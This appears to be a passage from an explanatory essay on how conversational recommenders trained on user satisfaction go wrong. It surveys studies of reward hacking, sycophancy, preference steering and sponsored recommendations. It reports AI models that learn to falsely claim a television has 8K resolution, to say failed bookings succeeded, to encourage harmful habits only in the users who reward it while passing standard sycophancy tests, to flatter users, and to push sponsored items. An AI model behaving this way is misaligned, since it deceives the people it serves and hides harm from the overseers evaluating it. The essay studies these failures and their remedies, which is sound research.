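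To test how a recommender handles changing preferences, researchers would need the same families to return over several months. At each visit, they could ask what the family now wants and compare the answers with the system's recommendations, without showing the system the answers. Some families' tastes would change and others' would not, so the test would penalise both a system that relies on old preferences for too long and one that drops them too soon. HorizonBench can simulate such changes in synthetic histories, but it can't show whether a family would rather answer another question or be recommended another cartoon it doesn't want.

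Long tests must also account for induced preference shifts. If the parents ask for horror after six months of horror recommendations, researchers could compare them with similar families who, by chance, used a different recommender over the same months. If far fewer of those families came to want horror, the system probably helped create the preference it was satisfying.

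## What goes wrong when satisfaction becomes the target?

Suppose a developer asks the family to rate each conversation and trains the recommender to earn higher ratings. The recommender can raise its ratings by making better recommendations, but also in ways that don't help the family, such as agreeing with whatever the parents say or describing *Alien* as milder than it is. Over time, it can also lead the family towards tastes that are easier to satisfy.

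Reward exploitation, often called reward hacking, happens when training raises a score without improving what the score was meant to measure. The short-video system that kept proposing "cat" and "toys" is a crude example that is easy to spot in the output, but reward hacking is harder to catch when users like the result.

### Overselling a film

Language models oversell films even before anyone trains them on ratings. In *Beyond Persuasion*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2024) had conversational recommenders talk to simulated users on ReDial and OpenDialKG, then used GPT-4 to check whether each explanation matched the facts about the film. The systems tended to fit their explanations to what the user had said, at the expense of accuracy. In one of their examples, a system presents *Mission: Impossible* as a comedy to someone who doesn't know the film.

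For three earlier recommenders built on language models, GPT-4 rated the explanation as highly credible in only 59 to 74% of accepted recommendations. Training on acceptances alone would also have rewarded the recommendations with less credible explanations. In the system proposed by the same study, a language model checks each explanation against stored facts about the film, without seeing the conversation, and rewrites it if necessary. This raised the share to 78% on ReDial and 88% on OpenDialKG.

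Their measure of persuasiveness would make a bad training target. It amounts to

(interest after the explanation − interest before) / (interest after the full facts − interest before)

Suppose the parents' interest in *Alien* starts at 1 out of 5 and would be 2 if they knew all the facts. An honest explanation that raises their interest to 2 gets a score of 1, while an explanation that raises it to 5 gets a score of 4. Qin and colleagues used the measure only for testing and scored credibility separately.

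*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a developer trains on satisfaction. A simulated shopper chooses between three products and has to ask an assistant about their features. Buying nothing is worth 0 to the shopper, and buying a product that lacks a required feature is worth −1. Buying a suitable product is worth the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when a $500 product would do is worth 0.5.

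In one study, researchers trained Llama 2 as a shopping assistant, using PPO on ratings given straight after the conversation. Satisfaction rose throughout training, but the real value to the shopper fell below zero, so the average shopper would have done better to buy nothing. When one shopper wanted a television with 8K resolution and none of the three available had it, the trained assistant claimed that two of them did. The same thing happened with a newer model that recommended restaurants and advised on courses. These are all recommendation tasks, but the assistant had three options to recommend from rather than a full catalogue.

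Delaying the rating largely fixed the problem. The simulated shopper bought the television and found out whether it had 8K before giving a rating. Training on these later ratings raised both satisfaction and real value. A language model predicted the outcomes and could be wrong, but the assistant couldn't improve its rating by misleading the shopper about them. Liang and colleagues also report better outcomes and higher satisfaction in an online study with people.

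This supports asking the family again after they have watched the film, at least as a way to catch false claims about it.

The usual penalty for moving away from the reference model is less useful against overselling. Suppose the reference model describes *Alien* honestly 90% of the time and flatteringly 10% of the time, and the flattering description earns two more points of reward. The formula for the best policy gives:

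| β (strength of the penalty) | Share of flattering descriptions |
|---|---|
| 5 | 14% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 0.25 | over 99% |

A strong penalty limits the damage, but it would hold back a better recommendation that earned the same two points just as much. If the reference model already oversells, a model kept close to it will keep overselling.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. If a parent asks about *Alien*, "It isn't really that frightening, is it?", agreeing will probably please the parent more than telling the truth, at least until they watch the film.

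Most of the evidence comes from general assistants. According to *PARROT* (2025), Sharma and colleagues analysed about 15,000 comparisons between replies and estimated that matching the user's beliefs made a reply about 6% more likely to be preferred. The bias is small, but training a model on such comparisons consistently rewards agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a later study by Cheng and colleagues, in which AI systems giving advice about personal relationships approved of users' actions more often than people did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical.

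The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI already combined several rewards, covering matters such as correctness and safety. Its early assessment was that the changes, taken together, had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how this can happen:

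| Reply about *Alien* | Main reward | User approval | Total, approval weighted 20% | Total, approval weighted 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's very frightening" | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| "It's not that bad" | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The honest reply scores highest until approval makes up about 43% of the total. Using several rewards therefore helps only while the accuracy reward has enough weight, and a developer who adds a new signal may unintentionally reduce that weight.

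User approval also influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because users had responded well. A trial that measures approval is unlikely to expose sycophancy, because a model trained to win approval will tend to score well on it.

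The account gives no figures and doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes, which included memory and fresher data. OpenAI says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. A recommender that keeps notes on the family might have the same problem, learning which films they like to hear praised as well as which ones they enjoy.

A developer could test for this directly. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) gives a general assistant the same decision twice, with the user leaning a different way each time, and checks whether the assistant changes the considerations it raises to match. A film recommender could be tested the same way, with one parent who hopes that *Alien* is suitable and another who hopes it isn't. The recommender should give both parents the same facts about the film.

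### Finding the users who reward bad advice

Six months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had trained language models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama 3 8B, which had already had safety training. In each round the model talked to simulated users, the users rated its replies, and the researchers trained it on the ratings with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single ratings instead of pairs. They used about 128,000 opening situations in four settings:

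| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | support for a harmful habit | encourage the habit |
| Booking a trip | no mention of a failed booking | say that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky action | a pleasant experience after taking the risk | leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | agreement | agree with even extreme views |

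The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, in conversations of only one or two turns. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging their habit. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training.

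An average over all users would hide such targeting. Suppose training raises the chance of a harmful reply from 1% to almost 100% for one user in fifty and changes nothing for the rest. The divergence from the reference model is about 4.6 for those users but averages only 0.09 over all users. A developer watching the average could easily mistake this for a harmless change in style.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, which worked only in part. The first, adding ordinary safety examples, did little even when those examples made up 75% of the training data. The second used GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model then learned to discourage people from booking at all, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

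The experiment shows what training can produce when some users reward bad advice, but it doesn't measure how many real users do so. The researchers designed the ratings and call the risky-action setting unrealistic. They found similar behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but those models are also old now. When they tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harm did not clearly increase.

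Later evidence comes from other kinds of reward. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for simulated customers. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, even though the models were told to be truthful. The GPT-4o update showed that ratings from real users may also push a model in a harmful direction, though OpenAI did not report that the model had targeted vulnerable people. Neither case shows a deployed recommender picking out the families who are easiest to mislead.

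### Steering towards an easier taste

A recommender can also raise its ratings honestly by changing what the family enjoys. Suppose the family watches one film a week for two weeks and rates each out of ten. They prefer gentle films but have already seen the best ones, so they would rate a gentle film 6 and a frightening one 3. If they watch a frightening film in the first week, though, they acquire the taste and rate a frightening film 10 in the second.

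| Plan | Week 1 | Week 2 | Total of the ratings | Total by their original taste | Total by their final taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two gentle films | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Two frightening films | 3 | 10 | 13 | 6 | 20 |

A system trained only on the current week's rating will suggest the gentle film, while one trained on the total will favour the frightening films, although nobody designed it to change the family's taste. If the total discounts later ratings, the frightening films score higher only if next week's rating counts for more than 75% as much as this week's.

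Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a more general result for a simple case with two possible tastes and a change that can't be undone. If the average reward is higher after the change, the policy that maximises ratings over a long enough period will always cause it. A larger initial loss in reward only lengthens the period needed. Even if the first frightening film earned −100, the second plan would overtake the first by the 28th film.

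This makes long-term rewards risky, but short-term rewards also cause problems. Clickbait gets clicks at first but loses the user's trust later, and a system that optimizes only for the next click doesn't account for that loss. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of time horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

An earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), measured such shifts in a simulated recommender without dialogue. Users' tastes started out similar and drifted towards whatever was convenient given the items they expected to see. The paper scored each recommender's choices against three sets of tastes: the user's tastes at the time (engagement), the user's original tastes, and the tastes the same user would have developed if shown random items, which it calls "natural" preferences.

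| Recommender | Engagement | By original tastes | By natural tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Trained on the long term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Trained on the long term, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The system trained for the long term produced the most engagement by shifting users toward tastes that made them easier to predict. Judged by users' original tastes, its recommendations had slightly negative value. The system trained on the next choice shifted tastes in the same direction, but less.

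The penalised system had the highest sum partly because it was trained to maximise that sum. The drop in engagement is more informative, at 30% compared with unpenalised long-term training. The paper calls this a "slight expense", but few companies would consider it slight.

A real developer can't observe tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 recorded sequences of ten choices. A recommender trained with the penalty on these simulated users had a true sum of 15.52, compared with 3.36 for one trained without it. Estimates based on the inferred tastes put the unpenalised system's sum too high, at 7.17, but still ranked the two systems correctly.

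These results show that the incentive can exist and that a penalty can counter it, but not how strong the incentive is in practice, because the researchers built the simulation so that some tastes were easier to serve. Random recommendations are a doubtful stand-in for life without the recommender, since a family shown random films might stop using the service.

### Whose preferences should count?

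The gentle plan scores higher (12 to 6) under the family's original taste, but the frightening plan scores higher (20 to 12) under their final taste. Carroll and colleagues argue in the 2024 paper that a developer must choose between such judgements. They compare eight rules for making that choice and find that each one either leaves room for unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful.

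The system had no chance to influence the earlier preferences, which is a reason to favor them. They can also include deliberate commitments. In one of the paper's examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. If the assistant complies when she later asks for fast food, it ignores that instruction.

But a system that always served the earlier preferences would keep recommending cartoons after the youngest child had left home. It could still push people to change, too. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him to write poetry, even after he comes to hate it.

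Later preferences are better informed by experience. The parents may never have seen a good horror film, and once they have, they know more about what they enjoy. People often judge a choice better after making it, which is also why the delayed ratings worked in the shopping experiment.

The weakness of this rule is that any successful influence counts as good. The paper's example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. Showing them to him loses 100 points the first time and gains 100 each time after that. If only his final judgement counts, converting him raises the score from the first step. If each step is scored by his view at the time, the total becomes positive at the third step. A survey six months later has the same weakness. It could reveal that a recommender had lied about *Alien*, but a recommender that had turned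 the family into horror fans would get full marks.

A third answer is to serve the preferences the person would endorse on reflection, with better information and without pressure. This doesn't automatically favor either their original tastes or their latest ones, and it matches how people tend to judge influence. If the system had led the family to subtitled films instead of horror, with exactly the same ratings, many people would say it had educated their taste.

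That example also shows the problem, because the ratings don't distinguish the two cases. Somebody has to decide which changes the family would endorse, and a developer who profits from longer viewing is badly placed to do so. Even if the right answer were known, the system could move people away from it, since Derek might on reflection endorse his wish to be a poet.

Carroll and colleagues propose a more cautious rule: the system may act only if every version of the person it could bring about would be at least as well off as if it had done nothing. In Bob's case, this rules out any action.

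A recommender could ask permission before changing course. For instance, it could tell the parents that it has mostly suggested gentle films and ask whether they'd like to try something darker. That would respect their earlier taste and leave room for a new one. This may be good enough for films, where the stakes are low, but the system also chooses how to word the question, and a reward for long-term viewing would favour whatever wording gets a yes.

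### When the operator wants a sale

In the cases so far, the developer was trying to please the user. A company that earns commission on some items may prefer to recommend those over items the user would like more. Several 2026 studies measured how language models handle this conflict.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as travel assistants with two flights to choose from. The system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) suggested favouring certain airlines without requiring it. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the other, yet 18 of the models recommended the sponsored one more than half the time. Among the newer models, Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than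 to those who seemed poor (49%).

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiment with ten open models and two of the original ones. Their first attempt gave a rate of 4.7%, because the language model acting as judge often ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict. After they fixed this and other faults, the open models averaged 47%. GPT-3.5 recommended the sponsored flight 61% of the time and GPT-4o 45%, compared with about 70% for both in the original study. The main finding seems sound, but the exact rates depend on details of the set-up and the model version.

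These models were not trained to sell flights. They were following a hint from the operator, so the study is about conflicts between the operator's interests and the user's rather than reward exploitation. But an experiment in which real people chose books suggests that user satisfaction would be a poor safeguard.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used a search page and others used a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were in fact sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero.

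| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, with instructions to persuade unnoticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

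Talking to a chatbot made little difference unless the researchers had told it to persuade. People in every chat group were more satisfied than those who used search, but no more confident that the book suited them. A developer who looked only at satisfaction would have preferred the persuasive chatbot to the search page.

The harm to each reader may have been small. Every book on offer matched the reader's request to some degree, and participants in all five groups were about equally willing to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. After learning which books were sponsored, a net 5% or so of participants in the persuasion groups changed their minds, compared with 1% in the search group. None of them had read their book by then, so the experiment can't show whether they would have enjoyed another one more.

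The chatbots raised doubts about the books that weren't sponsored and described them briefly and flatly. The conversations where they did this most were the most likely to end with the user choosing a sponsored book. Checking each explanation against the facts, as Qin and colleagues do, would miss most of this, because the chatbots seldom invented facts and a dull description of a good book can be accurate.

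Labels didn't help much either, and the fall from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance. Labels may work better on software than on people, since *Ads for Agents* (2026) cites two studies in which AI agents shopping for a user were less likely to pick an item marked as sponsored. The same paper notes that researchers wrote the ads and prompts in work of this kind, so the figures don't describe the ads that companies run. ChatGPT has carried ads since early 2026. When the ads launched, users could avoid them by paying for a higher plan or accepting fewer messages a day, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026).

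The most effective user control in these studies was a short request for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. When the simulated traveller made this request, the share of sponsored flights fell from 46.9% to 1.0% with the open models and from 53% to zero with the two OpenAI models. Maier and colleagues see this as a case for teaching people how to use AI, although users would have to suspect a problem before they thought to ask.

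They don't expect the same approach to protect people from harmful products. When a user in financial trouble asked for help and the sponsors were payday lenders, the open models promoted a payday lender in 96% of trials. The flights were also an easy case for requesting a table, because there were only two and the model had to list both. With a catalogue of thousands of films, the recommender chooses which ones to include.
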